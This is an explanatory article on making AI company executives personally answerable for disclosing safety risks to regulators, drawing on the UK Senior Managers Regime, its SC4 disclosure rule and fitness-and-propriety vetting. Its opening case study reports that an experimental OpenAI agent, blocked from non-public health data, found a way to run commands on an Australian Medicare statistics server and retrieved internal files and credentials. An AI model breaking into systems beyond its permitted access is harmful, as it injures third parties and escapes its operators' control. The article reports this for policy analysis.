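# Personal accountability of AI executives for telling regulators about safety risks

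## Who is answerable when an AI company withholds safety information

Personal accountability for safety disclosure means that a named manager, as well as the company, answers to a regulator when the company withholds information about a known danger. The best-known existing example is the UK's Senior Managers Regime, under which financial regulators approve the senior managers of banks, insurers and other firms, and each manager answers for a defined part of the business. Similar proposals for AI would cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies would have to disclose material safety information, meaning facts about a danger or a safety failure that could change what a regulator does.

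### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. The model was working as an agent, so it could browse and take actions on the internet by itself. According to the company's later statement, much of which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces, one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. On 18 June, early on 19 June in Australia, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server of the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI's review found no sign that the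 model had opened patient records.

Nobody noticed the Medicare incident at the time. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI began searching old training and test runs for similar behaviour. By 12 August its security team had written up the Medicare incident. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email the following afternoon, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian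 government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach to the public on 24 September and complained of the delay.

OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear.

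Eighty-four days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for roughly the first 55 days, so a duty to report what it knew could have shortened the delay by at most about 29 days. To shorten it further, the law would have had to require the company to look for breaches.

### Who had to speak

As far as the public record shows, nobody at OpenAI had a legal duty to tell the Australian government anything. Companies alone currently decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. In an 18 September brief for the responsible minister, officials also concluded that the breach had no regulatory implications.

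Australia has reporting duties in related areas. The Cyber Security Act 2024, as the consultancy Protiviti (2026) summarises it, gives businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or more 72 hours to report a ransom payment, but OpenAI had paid no ransom. Privacy law gives the holder of personal information 30 days to assess a suspected data breach. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes an audit that found Services Australia itself had missed that deadline. In this case the duty would fall on the victim of the intrusion, which held the data, and OpenAI says the agent took no personal information. A few AI statutes elsewhere require developers to report incidents, though they place the duty on the company.

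Whether the intrusion was a crime is a separate question, because a prosecution for it would not have addressed the four weeks of silence. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the intrusion raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The federal police later said that they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

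It is also hard to identify who was responsible for the four-week wait. The published accounts mention OpenAI's security team but do not name anyone who decided to wait. Kwon told the inquiry that people had treated the breach as a technical situation and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also quotes him as saying that the company had been looking for "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". If the actions were voluntary, OpenAI had not yet settled on the standard by which its email of 10 September would count as late.

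The government has since set out to create a legal standard. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them. The review recommended that ministers consider mandatory reporting with time limits, explore protections for developers who disclose, and look at reforms to the criminal law. One option is an offence for a company that develops a harmful model and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Another is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, though the recommendation doesn't specify whether individuals could face them. The government went further than the review on reporting. It said it would make immediate reports mandatory, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government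 website*, and it plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

The parliamentary inquiry's final report followed, with 46 recommendations. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants clear deadlines for incident reports and a "limited-use" protection. Regulators could not base penalties on information that the law had forced a company to hand over, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. This is a form of safe harbour, a legal promise not to use information reported in good faith to penalise whoever reported it. None of this is law yet, and these summaries of the recommendations don't identify which executive would have to make the report.

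### Duties, recipients and penalties

A duty to volunteer information is a duty to tell a regulator something it has not asked about. The more familiar duty is to answer its questions truthfully. Kwon was answering questions at the October hearing, but in mid-August no Australian official could have asked him the same questions, because none knew there was anything to ask about. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met Altman about a week before the government received formal notice. The story is weak evidence because it comes from an aggregator, and it does not indicate whether Altman then knew of the breach. An executive who did know could say nothing about it at such a meeting and still satisfy a duty to answer truthfully, provided the minister did not raise the subject.

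It also matters who receives the information. OpenAI emailed the victim, which needed the information to repair the portal. Australia had no AI safety regulator to notify, and its signals intelligence agency, which handles cyber defence, learned of the breach from Services Australia five days later. Officials do not always want the public told quickly, and the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A regulator can keep a report confidential while engineers fix the vulnerability, whereas a public announcement might show other attackers where it is. Investors also have a claim to information under securities law, which generally depends on whether a fact would matter to someone deciding to buy or sell shares. The theft of some aggregate health statistics might well not matter to them, even if a safety regulator would want to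 know about it the same day.

Liability can fall on the company, on a person, or on both. A fine on a company comes out of its owners' money, and the manager who made the decision may lose nothing. Personal liability means a penalty, ban or conviction that falls on a named individual. It is harder to establish because knowledge inside a company is scattered. An engineer may read the log, a security team write it up, a lawyer advise waiting for more facts, and the chief executive hear a two-line summary or nothing. A rule of personal liability has to specify who was responsible for telling the regulator, and whether managers are liable only for withholding what they knew or also for running a department in which staff never passed bad news to their superiors.

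Penalties differ in who imposes them and how much must be proved. A regulator imposes an administrative penalty itself, usually subject to appeal. The penalty may be a fine or, in UK finance, a prohibition order, which bars a person from some or all regulated roles. Courts decide civil liability. The claimant may be a victim seeking compensation or, in countries such as Australia, a regulator seeking a fine, and must usually show that the claim is more likely true than not. For a criminal conviction, a prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and the sentence can include prison.

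The last distinction is the state of mind the law requires. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person in the same post would, whether or not the person realises it. An executive who never arranged for test failures to reach the legal department may be negligent. Recklessness means seeing a risk and unreasonably taking it. An executive who suspects that a report describes something serious and leaves it unread for a month looks reckless. Intent means acting in order to bring about the result, which here is that the regulator does not find out. An executive who tells staff to keep the report from the regulator acts with intent.

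Whether an executive is liable can depend on whether the rule requires intent or only negligence. Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. If so, nobody set out to conceal anything, and there would be no violation of a rule against intentional concealment. Under a negligence rule, someone would still have to decide whether four weeks of checking was reasonable, and Kwon's own view in October was that it is better to inform "even with partial information".

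### Why regulators depend on developers

The Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The government's own systems had missed it, and Albanese said investigators would ask why.

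Part of the explanation is that the model was internal, so the full record of its instructions and actions was in OpenAI's logs. By October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search such records, using its own AI models on about 7,000 processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data. A regulator would need both the logs and a very large computing budget to do a search of that kind. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had gone through hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable Australian case, but the committee had no ready way to check this.

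The government still depends on the company after the first notice. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. The minister's brief eight days later included nearly the same assurance. But OpenAI's statement of 28 September, as reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Although OpenAI may have learned more in the interval, the minister had received a more reassuring account than the one the company eventually published.

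This is a single case, and a mild one in that the intrusion left traces on the victim's server. Once Services Australia's staff knew where to look, they could compare their own logs with what OpenAI had told them. A model's failure in an internal safety test may leave no trace outside the company, though regulators could also learn of it from employees who come forward or from independent researchers. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the inquiry's early advice, sent to Albanese on 12 October, was to place independent experts inside the leading companies to report findings and incidents. In its final report, the inquiry envisages these experts having "employee-like access". That would make regulators less dependent on the companies' own disclosures, though an embedded expert would still have had to find the Medicare run among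 the billions that OpenAI says it reviewed.

### Four proposals and the questions that divide them

There are four main proposals for making someone answerable:

1. A personal duty would require named executives to tell the regulator whatever it would reasonably expect to know, on the model of Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 (SC4) in UK finance.
2. Vetting would let people hold senior posts at frontier developers only if they passed a test of fitness and propriety, meaning honesty, competence and financial soundness.
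3. A criminal offence would expose executives to prosecution if they concealed serious dangers.
4. A duty on the company alone would require the developer to report and would penalise the developer if it failed to, without creating any new liability for its managers.

People who agree that OpenAI should have written to Canberra in August can still disagree about four questions. The first is whether the threat of a personal penalty leads managers to disclose information or gives them a reason not to look for it, given that OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back and searched. The second is what counts as material. Services Australia rated the breach as low in impact, while the Prime Minister thought it serious enough to raise with Altman himself. The third is the record in finance, including how often regulators there have punished a manager for staying silent. The fourth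 is how to apply a personal duty to disclose to frontier developers, including which executives would hold it and which regulator they would have to tell.

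## The case for a personal duty to volunteer information, as in UK finance

Under the Senior Managers Regime, named people in UK finance have a standing duty to tell their regulator what it would want to know, whether or not it has asked. The regime began with banks in 2016 and reached most of the industry in stages by 2019. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2025), it came out of recommendations by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. The Commission, an inquiry by members of both Houses, reported in 2013 on the culture and governance of British banks.

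### Why the duty falls on a person

The Commission complained that nobody could trace the failures of the 2008 crisis to individuals. Senior bankers said they had not known what was happening, or that a committee had made the decision, and either answer was hard to disprove. The regulator at the time approved people before they took up important posts, but its approval did not specify each person's responsibilities, so after a collapse investigators had to work out who had been in charge of what.

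A duty to disclose, worded much like today's SC4, had already been in the regulator's code for approved individuals since 2001. The reform added a record, made in advance, of who answers for each part of the business, so that the duty would clearly apply to somebody. Anyone who copies the duty for another industry has to copy the record too, because the duty was in force throughout the crisis and did not produce the accountability the Commission wanted.

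The argument for a personal duty starts with the FCA's view that a senior person is likely to have more access than other staff to information that matters to regulators, and the expertise to recognise it. The FCA sets this out in *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules*, the part of its rulebook that explains how it applies the rules on individual behaviour. A supervisor can only ask about things it already suspects, as the Medicare case showed.

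A duty on the company alone would cover the same information, but in a large company each manager who hears of a problem can assume that a colleague is reporting it. If one named person is responsible for the report, that person can't make this assumption, and everyone else knows whom to tell. The UK system requires a firm to say who is responsible for a subject before anything goes wrong, so anyone investigating a delay like OpenAI's would know whom to ask first.

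Another argument for a personal duty is deterrence. In its enforcement policy, the FCA describes disciplinary action against senior managers and other individuals as one of its key tools for deterring breaches. A manager who holds back bad news for a month may avoid disrupting a product launch, or may find that the problem turns out to be minor. The threat of a personal penalty gives the manager a reason to report the news promptly. A serious objection is that the threat may also make managers less keen to look for problems. Judging whether it does would require separate evidence.

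A general duty also covers events that nobody thought to list. Few legislators would have listed "an AI agent, while researching the cost of skin medicines, breaks into a government statistics portal" as a reportable incident, but a duty to disclose whatever the regulator would reasonably expect to hear about covers it. The drawback is that managers have to judge for themselves what the regulator expects.

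People who work under the regime mostly think it does what the Commission asked for. A joint FCA and PRA discussion paper in 2023 received 140 responses. The PRA reports that 88% of respondents agreed the regime made it easier to hold individuals to account, and 82% felt individual accountability supported the safety of firms and good conduct. Many respondents bear the regime's costs and had little reason to praise it, so the figures deserve some weight. But they reflect opinions about accountability in general, and do not measure whether regulators now hear of problems sooner.

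### How a responsibility gets a name

The regulators define certain posts, such as chief executive, chief finance officer and chair of the board, as senior management functions. A firm must give each function to the most senior person responsible for that area. The regulator then approves the person after a test of fitness and propriety.

The functions also cover executives elsewhere in a corporate group who have significant influence over the regulated firm, because someone with real power over a firm may hold no such title. *Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that in 2026 the PRA extended this coverage to owners, and their representatives, who take a continuing part in day-to-day management. An investor who only sits on the board as a non-executive director would normally not be covered.

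Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which records the parts of the business they answer for. The firm also keeps a separate map of its management structure and reporting lines. Some responsibilities come from a fixed list, and the firm must assign every one that applies to it, which makes it harder to leave an awkward subject out of everyone's statement. A large firm may split a listed responsibility between managers if it can justify doing so, although the FCA thinks a split between more than two will generally be inappropriate.

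These documents matter because of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the main statute for UK financial regulation. Section 66A gives the FCA three grounds for finding a person guilty of misconduct:

1. The person broke a conduct rule, such as SC4.
2. The person was knowingly concerned in a breach of the regulatory requirements by the firm.
3. The firm broke a requirement in an area for which the senior manager was responsible, and the manager had not taken the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

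Lawyers call the third ground the duty of responsibility. Under it, the regulator does not have to show that the manager knew of the breach. It only has to show that the breach fell within the manager's area, which the statement of responsibilities helps to establish, and that a reasonable manager would have done more.

Parliament's first version of the regime was stricter. If a senior manager's area broke the rules, the manager was guilty unless they could prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The Commission had wanted managers to bear this burden of proof. In 2016 Parliament moved it to the regulator, which must establish that the manager did not take reasonable steps. The amendment appears in Better Regulation's *Misconduct* (2016). The regime that other countries and industries now look to is therefore milder than the one its originators asked for.

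Even where one of the three grounds applies, section 66 lets the regulator act only if it is satisfied that action is appropriate in all the circumstances. It can then fine the person, censure them publicly, or suspend or restrict their approval. It may take action against the manager, the firm or both. Breaking a conduct rule is not in itself a crime.

For disclosure, the most useful ground is the breach of a conduct rule, because it can apply even when the firm has done nothing else wrong. Suppose a bank's payment system nearly collapses through nobody's fault, and the bank has broken no rule. The duty of responsibility would not apply, but a manager who knew about the near-collapse and did not tell the regulator could still have broken SC4. Under a similar rule, an AI executive could be in breach for withholding a dangerous test result, even if the company had broken no law in running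 the test.

### Speaking without being asked

The individual conduct rules apply to almost everyone who works in a regulated firm, apart from ancillary staff. The FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* (2016) adds four more for senior managers. SC1 to SC3 require a manager to take reasonable steps to control the business effectively, ensure it complies with regulation, and delegate to suitable people and supervise them. SC4 requires the manager to "disclose appropriately any information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice".

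SC4 requires the manager to disclose and does not contain the words "reasonable steps". Its flexibility comes from the words "appropriately" and "reasonably expect". SC4 also covers board directors. Since April 2026, all four senior rules have applied to people who stand in for an absent senior manager, so the duty to disclose still applies while a post is vacant.

Individual Conduct Rule 3 requires openness and cooperation with regulators. The FCA explains that it normally concerns how people respond to a regulator's requests, whereas SC4 applies even when the regulator has asked nothing. A person breaches Rule 3 by ignoring a request for documents without good reason, or by refusing to attend an interview. Good reasons can include legal privilege, the right to avoid self-incrimination and a court order. A bank's head of risk who honestly answers every question about last month's trading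 losses has complied with Rule 3. If she also knows that the bank's loss model has been wrong for a year and does not mention it, she may have broken SC4.

Junior employees have no duty under Rule 3 to report directly to the regulator unless reporting is part of their job. But if someone takes steps to influence a decision not to report, or tries to obstruct a report, the regulators will treat that person as having taken on responsibility for the decision. A communications director who pressed colleagues to hold back a notification until after a product launch could therefore be held responsible for the delay. This addresses part of the problem of scattered knowledge, because people who help to suppress a report cannot excuse themselves on the grounds that sending it was someone else's job.

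The duty extends beyond the FCA and PRA to other regulators with recognised jurisdiction over the activity and a power to call for information, which may include an overseas regulator. Related guidance under SC1 covers UK branches of foreign firms. If head office proposes a significant change of strategy that the responsible manager in Britain thinks is likely to break the rules, and the firm intends to go ahead, that manager should promptly inform the regulator. This would be a notable demand on local executives in the AI industry, whose largest companies have their headquarters in one country and customers around the world.

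### When a manager may decide not to report

Under the FCA's guidance, the central case of a breach is one where a manager responsible for reporting to the regulator knows of information, it would be reasonable to assume that the regulator would find it materially significant, and the manager fails to pass it on promptly. The phrase "reasonable to assume" makes the test objective, so a manager who sincerely thought the information was trivial can still be in breach if a reasonable person in the same position would have seen its importance.

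In judging a manager's conduct, the FCA expects to take two factors into account:

- whether the manager could reasonably have supposed that the regulator would find the information materially significant; and
- whether any decision not to report followed reasonable enquiry and analysis of the situation.

Many older descriptions of SC4 give three factors, including whether the information related to the individual or to the firm. That factor appeared in the earlier text of the FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* (2016), but the FCA deleted it from 1 September 2026. By then, the FCA had added guidance that SC4 covers both kinds of information, so the distinction probably no longer mattered. For example, managers should tell the FCA if they are charged with fraud or become insolvent.

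The enquiry factor helps address the worry that SC4 would lead managers to send regulators too much trivial information. It allows a manager to look into a matter, conclude on reasonable grounds that the regulator would not need to know, and record the decision. If the conclusion later turns out to be wrong, the enquiry counts in the manager's favour, but a manager who left a report unread cannot rely on this factor.

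The guidance gives less help to a manager who has decided to report but is still checking the facts, which is the reason OpenAI gave for its four-week delay over the Medicare breach. It says "promptly" without setting a number of hours or days. Under a rule like SC4, a regulator would have had to argue that some point in those four weeks was already too late, and a manager could have disputed that. A fixed deadline would be easier to enforce, but it only works for events defined in advance. The FCA's guidance on delegation suggests a way round this problem, which is that a manager unsure how serious a compliance problem is can discuss it with the FCA. Such an early conversation is easy where a supervisor already knows the firm.

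### Matters in somebody else's area

Senior managers often learn about problems in a colleague's area of responsibility. Under the FCA's guidance, a manager who comes across something they think the regulator could reasonably expect to be told about should first check whether it falls within their own responsibilities. An approved senior manager does this by looking at their statement of responsibilities. If the matter is their responsibility and disclosure is otherwise appropriate, the manager should make sure the regulator is told, but the notification can come from the firm.

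If a matter falls outside a manager's area, they may reasonably assume that the responsible colleague is dealing with the disclosure, unless they have reason to think otherwise. A manager who is unsure whose area it is, or whether a colleague is dealing with it, has to make enquiries. Since 2023 the guidance has also covered cases in which the firm has a duty to report. In those cases, a manager outside the area concerned should check that the firm has notified the regulator, unless they can safely assume that it has.

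The weak point in this arrangement is the permission to assume that a colleague will report. It lets the finance director disregard a safety problem because the chief risk officer surely knows about it. But a large firm probably needs this permission, since otherwise a dozen executives would each have to report the same event. The arrangement therefore depends on how clearly the managers' statements divide their responsibilities. If two managers could each read the other's statement as covering a failed test, both may have reasonable grounds for not reporting it, leaving the regulator uninformed.

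### What lawyers can keep back

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and a company that has discovered a dangerous failure will usually call its lawyers early. Under guidance that took effect on 24 April 2026, SC4 does not require a manager to hand over privileged communications, but the duty to report the matter still applies even if privileged documents also describe it.

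So if an outside lawyer writes a memorandum about a security failure, the manager may withhold the memorandum but must still report the failure if the regulator would expect to hear of it. Without this clarification, a firm might route every internal investigation through its legal department and then treat the findings as privileged. Even with the guidance, firms and regulators can still disagree about what counts as fact and what counts as legal advice, especially if a lawyer prepared the only written account of an incident.

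### Managers who do not know

As the FCA explains it, SC4 is about information that the manager has. The FCA's description of a breach refers to information "of which they are aware". The same chapter uses wider wording for Individual Conduct Rule 2, which requires skill and care. There, the FCA gives the example of a person who fails to give material information to a customer or to their own firm when they were aware of it "or ought to have been aware". The FCA did not use those words for SC4. The text of SC4 does not mention awareness, and the guidance is not a complete definition of a breach, so a tribunal might read the rule more broadly. But on the published guidance, an executive who never heard of a problem has not broken SC4 by failing to report it.

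This would let a chief executive avoid the duty by making it known that bad news is unwelcome. The FCA closes most of this gap through SC2, the duty to take reasonable steps to keep the business within the rules. A senior manager may break SC2 by failing to find out why an actual or suspected significant breach occurred. In April 2026 the FCA added two examples that deal directly with disclosure. One is failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the firm meets its own duties to notify the FCA. The other is failing to take such steps to make sure that employees, officers, agents and contractors pass on any reportable matter they become aware of, so that the firm can disclose it promptly.

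In the second example, a security engineer finds evidence of an intrusion and reports it to a mailbox that nobody senior reads. No senior manager knows about the intrusion, so SC4 does not apply to any of them. But under SC2, the manager responsible for that part of the business would still have to explain what steps they had taken to make sure such reports got through. This includes reports from contractors, which matters wherever outside specialists do the testing.

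Other rules deal with more blameworthy kinds of ignorance. A manager who delegates an issue and then disregards it, or accepts an implausible explanation from the person handling it, is likely to breach SC3. Individual Conduct Rule 1 requires integrity. In its guidance on harassment, bullying and similar behaviour, the FCA explains that a lack of integrity involves intention, recklessness or "turning a blind eye", for example by knowing that something is likely but avoiding confirmation. That explanation is not specific to harassment or bullying. An executive who suspected a serious failure and told staff not to look any further would risk breaching this rule as well as SC2.

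None of this amounts to a general duty to search for dangers. The new SC2 examples depend on the firm's existing obligations, mainly the FCA's Principle 11, which requires a firm to tell the FCA anything about itself that the FCA would reasonably expect to know. The duty to pass information upward begins once somebody in the firm knows it. In the Medicare case, the duty would have applied from 12 August at the latest, when OpenAI's security team had its findings in writing. To cover the weeks before that, a regulator would need a separate requirement to monitor the system. Financial rulebooks contain many such requirements, and SC2 makes managers answer for them. In an industry with few of them, managers would have much less to answer for under SC2.

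### The Irish and Australian versions

The PRA says that several countries have imitated the regime. Ireland's version, the Central Bank (Individual Accountability Framework) Act 2023, stays close to SC4. It requires people in senior roles to take reasonable steps to ensure that the Central Bank is told, promptly and appropriately, anything about the firm's business of which it would reasonably expect notice. The Act itself requires promptness, which the British regulators leave to guidance. Unlike SC4, it requires only reasonable steps, so a manager has a defence if a report fails to arrive despite sensible arrangements. It also covers in one sentence some of what Britain divides between SC4 and SC2.

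Australia's Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023 is less specific. It requires the senior people it covers to deal with the regulators openly, constructively and cooperatively, and to take reasonable steps to prevent certain serious failures by their firms. It has no separate personal obligation worded like SC4. An Australian regulator could argue that a manager who withheld bad news was not being open, but would be relying on wording closer to Individual Conduct Rule 3 than to SC4. The domestic model for executives is therefore a weaker guide on this point than the British or Irish one for Australian officials now considering what AI developers should have to tell them.

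### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The British government and regulators are trying to make the regime cheaper to run and aim to halve its regulatory burden. Most of the changes concern paperwork and appointments. Expectations on disclosure have instead increased, as the new guidance on SC2, legal privilege and personal information shows. The FCA did make one concession, on its proposal that staff should report matters upward "without delay". Some firms objected that this was stricter than the other senior manager rules. In its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the FCA agreed to drop the phrase to align the guidance more closely with SC4. Under the published guidance, disclosure to the FCA should be prompt.

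The current guidance also gives some protection to people who speak up. The FCA's examples of breaches of the integrity rule include subjecting a colleague to significant detriment for complying with Rule 3 or SC4, or for using the firm's whistleblowing procedures. A senior manager who reports a problem over the chief executive's objections can cite this example if the chief executive retaliates, and the chief executive then faces personal liability for the retaliation. The protection covers how colleagues treat the person reporting but not what the regulator may do with the report, so it is not a safe harbour.

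Changes to the rules on statements of responsibilities could make it harder to trace who was in charge. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to send regulators an updated statement after a significant change. If responsibilities change more than once in that period, firms need to send only the latest version. A manager might be responsible for a subject for ten weeks without the regulator ever receiving a statement that shows it. The PRA first proposed that banks and insurers supply every version, but dropped the proposal. Firms must keep their own records up to date, so after a failure an investigator could still find out who was responsible, but would have to rely on the records of the firm under investigation.

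HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out a further stage of reform that needs new legislation. The government intends to remove the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from the Act and leave the subject to the regulators' rulebooks. It also intends to repeal firms' statutory duty to notify regulators when they discipline somebody for breaking a conduct rule. Firms had complained that this duty made them report immaterial incidents. The regulators would keep their power to make conduct rules, on which SC4 depends, so the personal duty to volunteer information would survive.

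The Treasury explains the change by saying that Parliament put so much detail into the Act because confidence in regulatory oversight was low after the financial crisis, and that a decade of experience has shown that several of the statutory requirements add little to governance or conduct. A new regulator of AI developers would be closer to the situation in 2013 than in 2026, since it would have no record of supervision for anyone to trust. This is an argument for writing the core of the system into statute at first and loosening it later.

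According to the HM Treasury response, several firms also told the consultation that individual accountability in the UK deterred international candidates, particularly Americans. The firms were asking for lighter rules when they said this, and the response gives no figures for it. Even so, such an effect would matter a great deal in AI, because frontier developers compete for a small group of senior people, most of whom can choose where to work.

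### Whether anyone has proposed this for AI developers

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to apply the Senior Managers Regime to frontier developers. Such a proposal would have to identify the posts, specify who approves the people in them, list the responsibilities that a developer must assign, and include an equivalent of SC4 with guidance on what it covers.

The regime applies to AI indirectly. If a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, the senior manager responsible for lending is accountable for that use, and SC4 covers what the manager knows about the model's failures. The manager will usually know only what the bank has observed or the developer has chosen to tell it. Neither the FCA nor the PRA has approved the people at the developer who hold its safety test results.

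A similar duty for AI executives would be easier to draft than to interpret. SC4 is a single sentence with a few pages of guidance, but its meaning depends on what a particular regulator would reasonably expect to be told. Bank managers can work that out from the notification rules that apply to their firms, published guidance, and years of dealing with supervisors who tell them when they should have called sooner. OpenAI's executives had no such supervisor in Australia in August 2026.

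## The case for vetting executives: fitness and propriety tests

Vetting lets a regulator decide who may run a company before anything has gone wrong there. In the UK, nobody can become chief executive of a bank until regulators are satisfied that the person is fit and proper, and regulators can withdraw their approval later. At a frontier AI developer, the same power could keep out someone with a record of misleading regulators. It could also give current executives a reason to be open about safety risks, since a billionaire might not care about a fine but would probably mind losing the job.

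### What the test covers

The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* names three considerations as most important: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The FCA decides each case on its own facts and takes account of what the firm does, so the standard for running a global bank differs from that for running a small brokerage.

The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* has the longest list of relevant matters, including criminal convictions, adverse findings and settlements in civil cases, disciplinary proceedings, dismissal from a job or position of trust, and disqualification as a director. It also includes revoked licences, insolvencies and criticism from regulators, public or private, at a person's previous companies. No item automatically rules anyone out.

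The most important item for disclosure is paragraph 2.1.3G(13), under which the FCA considers whether the person has been "candid and truthful in all their dealings with any regulatory body". "Any" includes regulators outside finance, and the FCA looks at events abroad as well as in the UK.

For competence, the FCA's *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria* refers to training, experience and whether the person has enough time for the job. Financial soundness mostly concerns unpaid court debts and bankruptcy. The FCA does not normally ask for a statement of assets, and having little money does not in itself count against a candidate.

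Conduct in private life is also relevant if it shows a material risk that the person will break the rules at work, or if it is serious enough to undermine public confidence in regulation. The FCA treats dishonesty as relevant wherever it happens.

### From application to prohibition

The firm does the first checks, looking for criminal convictions and asking previous employers for regulatory references, which are standardised reports on a person's conduct, normally covering the past six years. The references make it harder to hide a bad record by changing jobs. If someone leaves during a misconduct investigation, the old firm should consider whether to mention the investigation in the reference, according to Linklaters' *UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes*.

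The firm then applies to the FCA or PRA for approval. The regulator can approve the candidate, approve them with conditions or for a limited period, or refuse. A refused candidate can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court.

After the appointment, the firm must consider at least once a year whether the regulator has grounds to withdraw its approval, and must notify the regulator if it thinks it does. For less senior staff who could still cause significant harm, the firm itself certifies their fitness each year, and the regulator does not approve them individually.

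The regulator has two ways to remove somebody it no longer considers fit. Withdrawing approval ends the person's right to hold a particular post at a particular firm. A prohibition order can cover a single function, a class of functions or all regulated work, at every firm. It has no fixed end date, though the person can ask the regulator to lift it. The regulator can also make an order against someone who has already resigned or who never needed approval. Breaching a prohibition order is a criminal offence.

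British regulators now want to vet fewer people. On 22 October 2026 the FCA and PRA proposed to abolish the annual certificates and to replace approval with notification for some senior posts, including the head of internal audit and the chairs of several board committees. According to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), firms would check these people themselves and then inform the regulator. Chief executives, chairs and heads of finance and risk would still need approval. So would heads of operations, because of the operational risks from AI and cyber incidents, although the regulators plan to review this after two years.

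Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the regime covers about 139,000 people, and that the FCA expects the reforms to cut annual compliance costs of £434.5 million by around 53%. Ending certification accounts for £133 million of the saving. The PRA expects about 43% fewer applications for approval, according to The Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Ireland's central bank also plans to vet fewer finance roles in advance. The Irish Times' *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting* (2026) reports that an external review found the Irish list of pre-approved roles significantly longer than lists elsewhere.

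Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that the change to notification could let unsuitable people through. But neither country plans to stop vetting the most senior executives. AI regulation should probably follow the same approach, with regulators vetting a handful of executives at each developer and employers vetting the hundreds of researchers below them.

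### How vetting and disclosure support each other

Under the FCA's guidance on SC4, managers should report most events on the honesty list if those events would weigh significantly against them. They should also report any failure to meet the standard of candour in paragraph 2.1.3G(13). A bank executive who has misled a regulator in another country is therefore supposed to tell the FCA, and keeping quiet would be a further breach.

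Failing to be open with a regulator can also make a person unfit. In *Frensham v FCA* (2021), the FCA had withdrawn an independent financial adviser's approval and prohibited him from regulated work after a court convicted him of attempting to groom a child under 16. According to JD Supra's summary, the Upper Tribunal thought the conviction alone did not justify a prohibition order, because the FCA had to show more than a serious offence unconnected with his work. The tribunal still upheld the order because he had shown a lack of integrity by not being open with the FCA during the criminal investigation and later proceedings by the Chartered Insurance Institute.

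The case suggests that a regulator may find concealment easier to act on than the underlying conduct, because it only has to decide whether the person should have disclosed the event, not how bad the event was. The FCA's ban on Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, also depended on what the regulator had been told. This could be useful for AI, because experts may disagree for years about how dangerous a test result was, while a regulator can establish fairly quickly whether an executive withheld it.

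Vetting also gives the regulator information it would not otherwise have, because an application for approval names the people who will be in charge and includes references from their previous employers. References would be especially valuable in AI, where senior staff often move between a few rival companies. Suppose a head of safety tells colleagues to withhold an incident report, resigns when the company starts asking about it, and applies to a competitor. Without a reference system, the competitor may hear only that the person left to pursue other interests.

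### Vetting in the euro area and in US brokerage

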